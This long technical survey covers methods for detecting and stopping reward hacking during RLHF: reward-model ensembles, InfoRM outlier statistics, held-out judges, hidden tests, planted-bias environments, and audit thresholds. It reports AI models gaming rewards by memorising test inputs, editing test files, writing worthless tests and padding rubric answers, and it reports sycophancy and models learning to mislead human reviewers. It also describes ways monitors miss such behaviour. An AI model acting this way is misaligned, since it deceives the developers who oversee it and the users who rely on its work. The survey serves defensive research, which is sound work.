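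Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO with no KL penalty, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted reward reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without any notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the gold reward fell considerably. An ensemble may therefore let a developer use a much weaker KL penalty, which leaves the policy freer to improve.

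Four or five reward models worked noticeably better than three, with little difference between four and five. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The benefit also held with proxy reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

The design of this experiment favoured ensembles, however, because the gold model used to evaluate the policies had also produced the labels. If the gold model scored long answers higher, long answers counted as better. The random label errors also didn't consistently favour any kind of answer. But human preference labels can contain a bias that every reward model learns.

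### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got more mixed results. They compared ensembles whose members came from five separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. For Reddit posts, with best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, summaries chosen with the separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensembles that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for the average single model.

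In reinforcement learning, reward hacking was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences evaluated the results. A language model that had not seen those preferences found more hacking, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

The researchers also found five habits that ensembles failed to prevent, because all the members rewarded them:

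- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the preference data, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original posts.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary is harder to contradict.

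Adding more reward models doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the score from model i is

rᵢ = g + b + eᵢ

where g is the gold reward, b is an error that every model shares, and eᵢ is an independent error with variance σ². Averaging n models reduces the variance of the independent error to σ²/n, so five models cut it to a fifth. The shared error b remains at full size. It also has no effect on the spread, because the spread depends only on how the models differ.

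*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* formalizes this argument. As the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the optimal policy for the models' average reward. That policy is also optimal for the gold reward if the models' errors average out, but if the models share a bias, the trained policy converges to the biased optimum instead. The 2026 proof supports both earlier experiments.

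Other later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need, for example by training small add-on modules for one shared model or by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Both approaches have mostly used models from the same pretraining run. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, such ensembles were less diverse and less effective than those built from different pretraining runs. Averaging the weights also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

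Researchers have also tried to remove shared errors by changing the reward model itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Its training objective rewards keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalises keeping anything else. The compression is meant to discard features such as length unless they matter to people.

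With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained with InfoRM won more comparisons than they lost against all three kinds of ensemble, for each of four policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on each of four test sets. For Llama2-7B on prompts about helpfulness, InfoRM won 44.0% of comparisons with a worst-case ensemble and lost 17.7%. But InfoRM still showed some reward hacking on prompts about harmful requests, so compression did not remove all the errors.

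### Designing a stop based on disagreement

Almost all the evidence on reward model ensembles is about using disagreement as a penalty. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both measured disagreement during reinforcement learning, but they trained for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when disagreement rose. Their measurements still help in designing a hard stop, which needs a statistic, a set of prompts and a baseline.

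The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for each response, averaged over many responses. In Coste and colleagues' runs with clean labels, this variance almost tripled when the policy trained on the mean score. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. A fixed threshold that suited one ensemble would therefore have been badly wrong for the other, but a threshold of twice the starting variance would have stopped both runs.

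However, a penalty on disagreement can keep a trigger that uses the same ensemble from firing. With noisy labels and the uncertainty-weighted reward (λ = 0.1), the variance rose by only about 20%, because the policy was avoiding responses that would increase it. Some of that stability reflects a real reduction in over-optimisation. But because the penalty applies only to disagreement, it also steers the policy towards errors that all the models share. A developer who wants both the penalty and the trigger could train separate reward models for the trigger.

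The average variance can barely change while a hack is still rare. If the usual variance is 0.5 and the exploit that fools one model, with a variance of 1.88, appears in 1% of responses, the average rises by less than 3%. A more sensitive statistic is the share of responses whose variance is above the reference policy's 99th percentile. That share starts at 1%, and the exploit would roughly double it if its variance is above the cut-off.

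At each check, the current policy should generate new responses to a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. If the developer used the training batches instead, a batch of unusual prompts could increase the variance without any change in the policy. The baseline should come from the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. For each prompt, the developer can also subtract each reward model's average score for the baseline responses from its raw scores, which removes their arbitrary offsets.

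Rank correlation avoids the problem of offsets. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses to each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. This correlation fell during RLHF, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. But it can also fall harmlessly, when the policy's five responses become almost equally good and small random differences determine their order.

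### InfoRM's early stop

The closest tested hard stop monitors a single reward model's internal representation of the responses. Miao and colleagues found that responses with obvious signs of reward hacking were outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation, far from the responses of the starting model. Their statistic, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of such outliers. It works as follows:

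1. InfoRM converts a set of responses from the starting model into vectors of, say, 128 numbers. The developer calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
2. InfoRM converts each new response from the policy into a vector s in the same way.
3. The squared distance of the new response from the starting model's responses is D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it is in a direction where the original responses vary little.
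4. If the original vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, D² follows a known chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, it averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time.
5. The statistic is the percentage of new responses above that 1% cut-off.

It should therefore start at about 1%. In Miao and colleagues' runs with an ordinary reward model, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The choice of distance mattered because neither straight-line distance nor the angle between vectors clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones.

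Miao and colleagues tested early stopping on Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023. An ordinary reward model provided the reward, and InfoRM's outlier statistic determined when to stop. Stopping early substantially improved the policy's win rate on general instructions and on prompts about helpfulness. It also worked better than using the same reward model with a KL penalty, even though they had tuned the penalty's weight over eight values from 0.0001 to 1. They attribute this to the KL penalty restricting the policy too much throughout training.

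The result shows that a hard stop can beat a soft penalty, but it covers only one small, old policy. The judge was also old, a GPT-4 version from November 2023. The same version identified the hacked responses by checking for repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, so a response that misled it would have looked like a success in both measurements.

The published stopping rule comes from the group's earlier conference paper, *InfoRM* (2024), and uses an older statistic called the cluster separation index. To calculate it, the developer groups similar responses from the policy, measures the distance from the centre of each group to the nearest response from the starting model, and adds up these distances, weighted by group size. Training stops at check t if

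|Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁| > 10 × the average of all earlier changes

where Cₜ is the index at that check. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The paper reports no results from applying the rule, which has an obvious weakness. If the index rises by 2 at every check, each change equals the average of the earlier ones, so the rule never stops training, however high the index gets. It also reacts to a sudden fall, since it ignores the direction of the change.

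To use either statistic, a developer has to train an InfoRM model, even if another model provides the reward, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that detection lags behind the hacking and that it requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts.

A developer can use the same distance as a penalty by subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. Miao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this is equivalent to optimising for the worst case over a continuous range of plausible reward models instead of five trained ones. On helpfulness prompts, using Llama2-7B with InfoRM as the reward, this penalty won 57.0% of comparisons with a KL penalty and lost 13.0%. On prompts about harmful requests, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%.

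### When disagreement falls but the hack remains

Disagreement among reward models can rise and then fall as a policy learns to hack. At first, the policy may try many unusual responses, including some that fool only one or two models. If it then finds an exploit that fools all five, it will use that exploit more and more. In the earlier table, the third response has a higher mean score than the second (3.0 versus 1.3) and a much lower variance (0.02 versus 1.88). A developer who saw only the variance might think the policy had recovered.

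A trigger would have to fire during the temporary rise in disagreement, and a policy that went straight to the shared exploit might never cause that rise. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on examples far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Falling disagreement is therefore reassuring only if some other measure of quality is also improving.

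The extra computation is another limitation, though a trigger needs less of it than a penalty. Suppose training produces 512 responses per step. With five reward models instead of one, a penalty requires 102,400 extra scores every 50 steps. A trigger that checks 500 responses every 50 steps needs only 2,500 scores from its five models, plus the computation to generate those responses. For either method, the developer must first train the ensemble. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model is fairly cheap, but pretraining five large models separately, which works better, would be far too expensive for most developers.

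### Does cautious earlier training make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy close to its starting point before reinforcement learning begins makes reward hacking worse, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar responses cause it. They first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a fixed set of preferences with DPO, whose coefficient β works like the weight on a KL penalty. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using an ensemble of three smaller reward models for the proxy reward and accuracy on the problems as the gold reward.

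| β in the first stage | Hacking measure in the second stage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Runs with more conservative training in the first stage had higher measurements of hacking in the second, but this is weak evidence that the conservative training caused more hacking. The second stage also had a KL penalty that depended on β, so the runs differed in two ways. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, far from the statistical significance the paper reports.

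The hacking measure is also unreliable. It divides the proxy and gold rewards by their starting values, subtracts one from the other, and adds up the gap only when the proxy is ahead. Reward hacking should put the proxy ahead, but it was behind for most of training. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the starting proxy reward was close to zero.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, and that the policy then exploits the reward models faster. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, after the first stage (0.81 to 0.82). The proof in the paper's appendix also shows that entropy should rise with β, which contradicts the claim it is meant to support. The experiment therefore doesn't justify lowering β. It doesn't support using disagreement as a trigger either, because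 average disagreement was only 16% higher in the run with the most measured hacking than in the run with the least.

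## Checking training against a judge kept out of the reward

The members of a reward-model ensemble usually learn from the same preferences, so one exploit can earn high scores from all of them. A developer can instead compare the training reward with the scores of a held-out judge, often a stronger evaluator that is too slow or expensive to run on every training response.

### Why a widening gap is informative

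At regular intervals, the developer scores the current policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts with both the training reward and the held-out judge, and tracks the gap between the two average scores. *EvalStop* (2026) uses a similar check as a hard stop, ending a run after several consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint.

The judge has to stay out of the reward because training would otherwise favour responses that it scores too highly. Using it only to choose checkpoints also favours such responses, though much less.

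A high reward is weak evidence of anything, since real improvement and hacking both raise it, and a high KL divergence shows only that the policy has moved. The gap can say more. Suppose a run produces these scores:

| Step | Training reward | Held-out judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 200 | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| 300 | 85 | 48 | 37 |

The gap at step 100 may only mean that the training reward is more lenient than the judge. By step 200 the gap is wider, but both scores have risen, which could happen if the two evaluators' scales differ. Between steps 200 and 300, the judge's score falls by 7 points while the reward rises by 10. Constant leniency can't explain that, because it adds the same amount to the reward at every step and so doesn't affect the change between steps.

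Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Rubric Dropout*. They treat only the divergence of the two curves as a sign of hacking, not the size of the gap between them. The argument assumes that the judge's errors stay about the same as the policy changes, and they acknowledge that the comparison alone can't establish this.

### Two preference models in 2022

The original version of this check appeared in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They then trained policies against the "train" preference model and used the "test" preference model only to score those policies.

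The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. The researchers repeated the experiment with policies and preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores eventually diverged in every case, and larger preference models were more robust.

This check needed only one extra preference model and no new human data. But the two models differed only in which half of the comparisons they had learned from, so they could share any error that ran through the whole dataset. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Both halves presumably contained that preference, and a policy that learned to invent links could have scored well with both models. The paper warns that the two models' failures may be correlated.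 It describes human comparisons of successive checkpoints as the rigorous test, but says they are slow and expensive.

### A stronger language model as judge

For open-ended tasks, developers now often use a language model to score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The natural choice for a held-out judge is a stronger language model from another company. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they scored the policy with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token.

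That price limits how much a developer can check. If the training judge scores 512 responses per step, it scores 10,240 in 20 steps. Checking 1,000 responses with a judge that costs 20 times as much per response would cost nearly twice as much as those 20 steps of scoring.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Neither decline was visible in the reward curves. Over the last 200 steps, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run.

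Yang and colleagues also found that responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports the view that the policy was hacking the rubric. Almost all of the training judge's errors favoured the policy. It rarely rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted.

An average gap mixes old errors with new ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* isolates the new errors by checking only the criteria that the training judge has started to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. It counts a new credit as false if a panel of three leading models unanimously rejects it. The share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger training judge.

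The panel is expensive, and the same paper offers a cheaper signal that needs no judge:

1. The developer puts the rubric in the prompt, and the policy writes ten responses to each question.
2. The policy's own probabilities show how likely it would have been to write those responses without the rubric.
3. The difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over tokens, shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks.

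In all four main runs, this signal was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint every time, even when the panel's score had already started to fall. The signal shows when the policy has stopped getting better at following the rubric, but not whether the rubric is bad.

### Hidden tests beside visible ones

For code, a developer can keep some tests out of the reward. Running these hidden tests takes few resources, but someone has to write them so that they differ usefully from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has both kinds of test for 30 large programming tasks. If the task is to build a database, the visible tests check each type of query separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of query types.

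Every coding agent Zhao and colleagues tested passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test results was larger on bigger projects, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. They tested finished agents and did not track the gap during reinforcement learning. They also count the whole gap as reward hacking, although a genuine attempt with a bug in how its features interact would also produce a gap.

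In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how often hidden tests mislead. They gave three commercial coding agents hard programming problems and held back up to ten tests for each problem. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, nine submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged four of the nine to be legitimate attempts, three to be heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, and two to be reward hacks. Three other heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

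Language models that read the code did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no known case. But the whole dataset had only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers checked few of the submissions that no method had flagged, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed.

### A secure verifier beside an exploitable one

Researchers can measure hacking more precisely by pairing a verifier that has a known weakness with one that doesn't. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both the solution file and the test file, and it earns the reward if the test passes. A separate program checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle. This check is exact, takes almost no compute, and never affects training.

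Two of eight ordinary models learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Several of them learned to hack this time, and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually hacked 96% of the time. The paired verifiers showed that the reward rose as real success collapsed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same design for competitive programming, computing the reward with a leaky evaluator and using a strict one only for auditing.

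If a secure verifier takes little compute to run, a developer should normally train against it. Training against a weaker verifier and checking the results with the secure one makes sense for research, or when the secure one is too slow to run on every response. This check can detect only the weaknesses that the secure verifier closes.

A gap between the training reward and a secure verifier's score doesn't always mean the policy is hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted weakness. In one run, many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs whose errors the weaker verifier's tests had missed. EleutherAI also proposes adding "canaries", which are easily hackable problems, to an evaluation set to show when a policy begins to hack, but it has not yet reported how well they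 work.

### Periodic human review

Human reviewers are the most expensive judges, but they can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users about almost anything. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the benchmarks looked good and that users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for excessive agreement that could have confirmed this. It withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

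Training can also make human review less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after RLHF. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on a question-answering task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on a programming task. If reviewers only approve or reject answers, a developer could therefore see approval rates rise even as the answers get worse. Reviewers need a way to check correctness, such as running the program or consulting the right answer.

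### CHERRL: hacking with a known starting point

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so nobody can say how quickly a check caught it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with CHERRL, a training environment in which they plant a bias in the judge themselves. The training reward is

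reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from a language model applying the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the response, and 0 otherwise. The clean score in effect serves as a held-out judge without the planted bias, though it keeps any other biases the language model has.

Wang and colleagues tested biases toward four features: particular words or phrases, a warm conversational tone, a rigid three-part format, and praise for the response itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on instruction-following and on health questions, eight runs in total. The model learned to exploit the bias in six runs, but it did not discover the tone bias on instruction-following or the format bias on health questions.

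They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both crossed their thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The results usually fell within 50 steps of each other, but for the format bias they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because that bias developed gradually.

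The onset of hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478. The policy took longer to exploit a bias if the favoured feature rarely accompanied good answers early in training. On instruction-following, the odds that a response contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful responses as for unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and hacking began at step 478. A plausible explanation is that ordinary learning makes a feature more common if it already accompanies success, so the policy finds the bonus sooner.

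The damage was easy to miss with the wrong evaluation. After training with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7% on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% after training without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, it scored slightly higher than the policy trained without the bias (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style happened to suit that benchmark's judge.

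### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that searches a run's log for the start of hacking. It can see the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall rewards, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It typically compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common that feature is at various steps, and then narrows down when it started to become more common.

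The table compares its estimates with two baselines that use the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The other is a fixed monitor that reads the policy's chain of thought and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Task and planted bias | Onset | Detector | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | Missed |
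| Health, phrases | 91 | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Instructions, words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detector's errors add up to 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. Claude Code's errors add up to 198 steps with the same model, and to between 269 and 420 with Anthropic's models. The fixed monitor missed half the runs, and giving it the rewards did not help. It judges each step separately, so it can't detect that a phrase that looks harmless in one response has spread to all of them.

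The detector's lead over Claude Code in total error is less secure than it looks, because it comes entirely from the run with favoured words. On the other five runs, Claude Code with the same model was off by 94 steps in total and the detector by 104. Most of the detector's error came from the format run, though, where its estimate was still within the range of plausible onsets.

All six runs contained hacking, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues also planted only one bias per run, while real judges have several at once. The detector read each log after the run had finished, so it could use late, obvious examples to find earlier ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the detector to choose which checkpoint to restore than for using it as a live trigger. The detector costs about five cents per run, so a developer could easily afford to use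 it to choose a checkpoint.

### How a held-out judge goes wrong

A held-out judge may share the training reward's errors. As in an ensemble, a shared error raises both scores equally, so the policy can exploit it without widening the gap between them.

Choosing a judge from another company only partly solves this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even across providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. So agreement between two models isn't automatically independent confirmation, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out. A jury of smaller judges from several companies can still reduce bias.

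The shared error can also be in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three panel models compared the starting model with one trained against a strong judge on medical questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and very little of it penalised errors or padding. A developer should therefore have at least one judge score responses without the training rubric.

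If a policy overtakes its judge during training, the judge may mark correct answers as wrong, and the widening gap would be a false alarm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge underrated models more accurate than itself. Each judge also overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers.

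That calibration can go out of date as the policy's responses become less familiar. Anthropic's 2022 preference models were 74% accurate at predicting human choices between responses from the earliest models, but only 67% accurate for responses from the newest policies, even after training on examples of both. The paper attributes this to better responses being harder to tell apart. To address it, Anthropic collected new comparisons from the latest policies and retrained the preference models about once a week. The equivalent for a held-out judge is to have people periodically label a small sample of the current policy's responses and check whether the judge's error rate has changed.

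Hidden tests can also reject real improvements. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in that coding benchmark, at least 59.4% of which had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI later found that roughly 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were flawed, some because they were too strict. If a policy learns a valid approach that such tests reject, its hidden score falls while its visible score rises, as it would with hacking. Before rolling back a run, a developer should read some of the responses on which the two evaluators disagree.

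## Thresholds, delays and rollback

Even with a good signal, a hard stop can also come too late if the developer checks the signal too infrequently, because reward hacking sometimes goes from rare to dominant within a few dozen training steps.

### Missed hacks and false alarms

If the policy hacks the reward in 2% of episodes and the developer audits 150 episodes at random, the chance that the audit finds no hacks is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, the developer needs to audit roughly 3/p episodes, where p is the hack rate. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 episodes.

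Finding one hack is easier than confirming that the rate has reached 2%. If the rule fires only when the audit finds at least three hacks in 150 episodes (2%), it will miss a true hack rate of exactly 2% in 42% of audits. A rule that fires on a single hack misses far less often, but it needs an auditor that almost never flags honest episodes. An automated auditor that wrongly flags 1% of honest episodes would trigger that rule in 78% of audits, even if the policy never hacked.

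EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes how importance sampling can estimate very low hack rates with fewer samples. The developer writes the first few words of a chain of thought that leads towards an exploit, lets the policy continue from there, and measures how often it hacks. The developer then multiplies that fraction by the policy's own probability of writing those words. If the policy would write them once in 10,000 responses and hacks half the time afterwards, hacks by this route occur in 0.005% of responses. The developer could detect this with a few dozen samples, whereas random auditing would take about 60,000. The method covers only exploits that someone has thought of, and EleutherAI's experiments are meant to test how accurate it is.

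False alarms accumulate over a long run. If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the expected number is five. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over those 1,000 checks to 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 19,500 per check.

Reviewers who expect false alarms may dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags that automated monitors had raised on training environments, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

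A common remedy is to require several breaches in a row, as Chen and colleagues did with their five-step KL rule. Requiring two breaches reduces the chance of a false stop in 1,000 independent checks from 99.3% to about 2.5%, but adds at least one checking interval to the delay, and often more. At a constant hack rate of 2%, the audit that fires at three hacks in 150 episodes takes an average of 1.7 checks to fire once and 4.7 to fire twice in a row.

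The developer can instead require two different signals to cross their thresholds at the same check. If each has a 0.5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance of a false stop is again about 2.5%. This adds no fixed wait, but the rule can't trigger until the slower signal has reacted. If each signal independently detects a real problem 80% of the time, both detect it at the same check only 64% of the time.

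Independence is doubtful for both remedies. A broken test server could cause false alarms at several consecutive checks and in two signals at once.

The developer can respond to the first breach without waiting for more training, by auditing another 1,000 episodes from the same checkpoint. These should contain about 20 hacks if the hack rate is 2%, but only about one if it is 0.1%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar escalation, in which detectors check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

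### The cost of a late check

Consider an illustrative run in which the policy hacks 0.1% of episodes at the start and the odds of a hack double every 10 steps. After t steps, the odds are

(0.001 / 0.999) · 2^(t/10)

The hack rate passes 2% near step 43 and 50% near step 100. A developer who checks every 50 steps could check at step 43, just before the rate reaches 2%, and not check again until step 93, when the rate is close to 40%. With 512 responses per step, the policy produces about 140 hacks in the first 43 steps and about 3,500 more in the next 50.

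The table gives the highest hack rate the policy could reach before a rule with a 2% threshold fires, assuming every check measures the rate perfectly.

| Steps between checks | One breach required | Two breaches in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 40% | 95% |

Requiring two breaches to trigger the rule adds little delay when checks are frequent, but if checks are 50 steps apart, the policy could be reward hacking in almost every episode before the second breach is detected. A developer who requires two breaches to avoid false alarms should therefore also check more often.

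Training may also continue while people investigate. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false before it expects them to pause the activity. If a training step takes five minutes, that delay allows six more steps, which would raise the odds of a hack by half in the illustrative run.

### How fast hacking takes over

Measured speeds vary widely. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest. The reward included a hidden bonus for using a particular word, so the researchers could measure the hack exactly. The last column is calculated from their results.

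| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Steps for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 10.9 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5.4 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5.7 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 3.0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 3.1 |

Doubling every 10 steps is therefore near the slow end for these runs. The lowest starting frequencies are imprecise because they correspond to just one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses. Even the rarest word was spreading quickly by the end, so a hack that almost never appears before training can still take over.

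The difficulty of the intended task also affected how quickly hacking emerged. In a separate set of writing tasks with a hidden bonus for the word "silver", hacking reached 50% after 38 steps when the visible requirements were nearly impossible to meet, and after 47 when they were trivial. It took 77 steps when the policy could steadily improve at the intended task. When getting better at the intended task can't raise the reward any further, the policy has little left to learn except the hidden bonus.

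Prime Intellect also found that the spread of the hidden reward within groups of responses peaked within two steps of when hacking took off. This peak would make a poor trigger because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome is largest when the outcome occurs half the time, so about half the responses would already contain the hack.

Larger models can change just as quickly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the hack rate reached about 100% within 24 steps, so a check every 50 steps would not have run before then. By contrast, EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

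### Predicting the onset before training

A developer who knew roughly when hacking would take over could check more often around that point or choose a different training recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator built to predict that point. The paper defines onset as the first step at which the policy hacks at least half of its responses, which would be step 100 in the illustrative run.

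The simulator doesn't model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, and then repeats three operations:

1. It draws a batch of simulated responses from these probabilities.
2. It compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the log-odds of correct responses and hacks on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

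Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new Δ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where Δ is the change in log-odds since the start of training and η is the learning rate. A and b depend on the batch, and Deng and colleagues learn that dependence from real runs. The term b represents how a rewarded hack on one prompt makes hacking more likely on another.

The data came from 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems with small Qwen3 models. In most of these runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own worthless tests. Hacking still became dominant under the default settings, which included a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

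After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when Deng and colleagues estimated the median from five real runs of each recipe. Both methods had zero error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because no run reached the 50% mark. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one larger run about 49, so the simulator uses less compute than running each recipe once on the larger model when a developer compares more than about three recipes.

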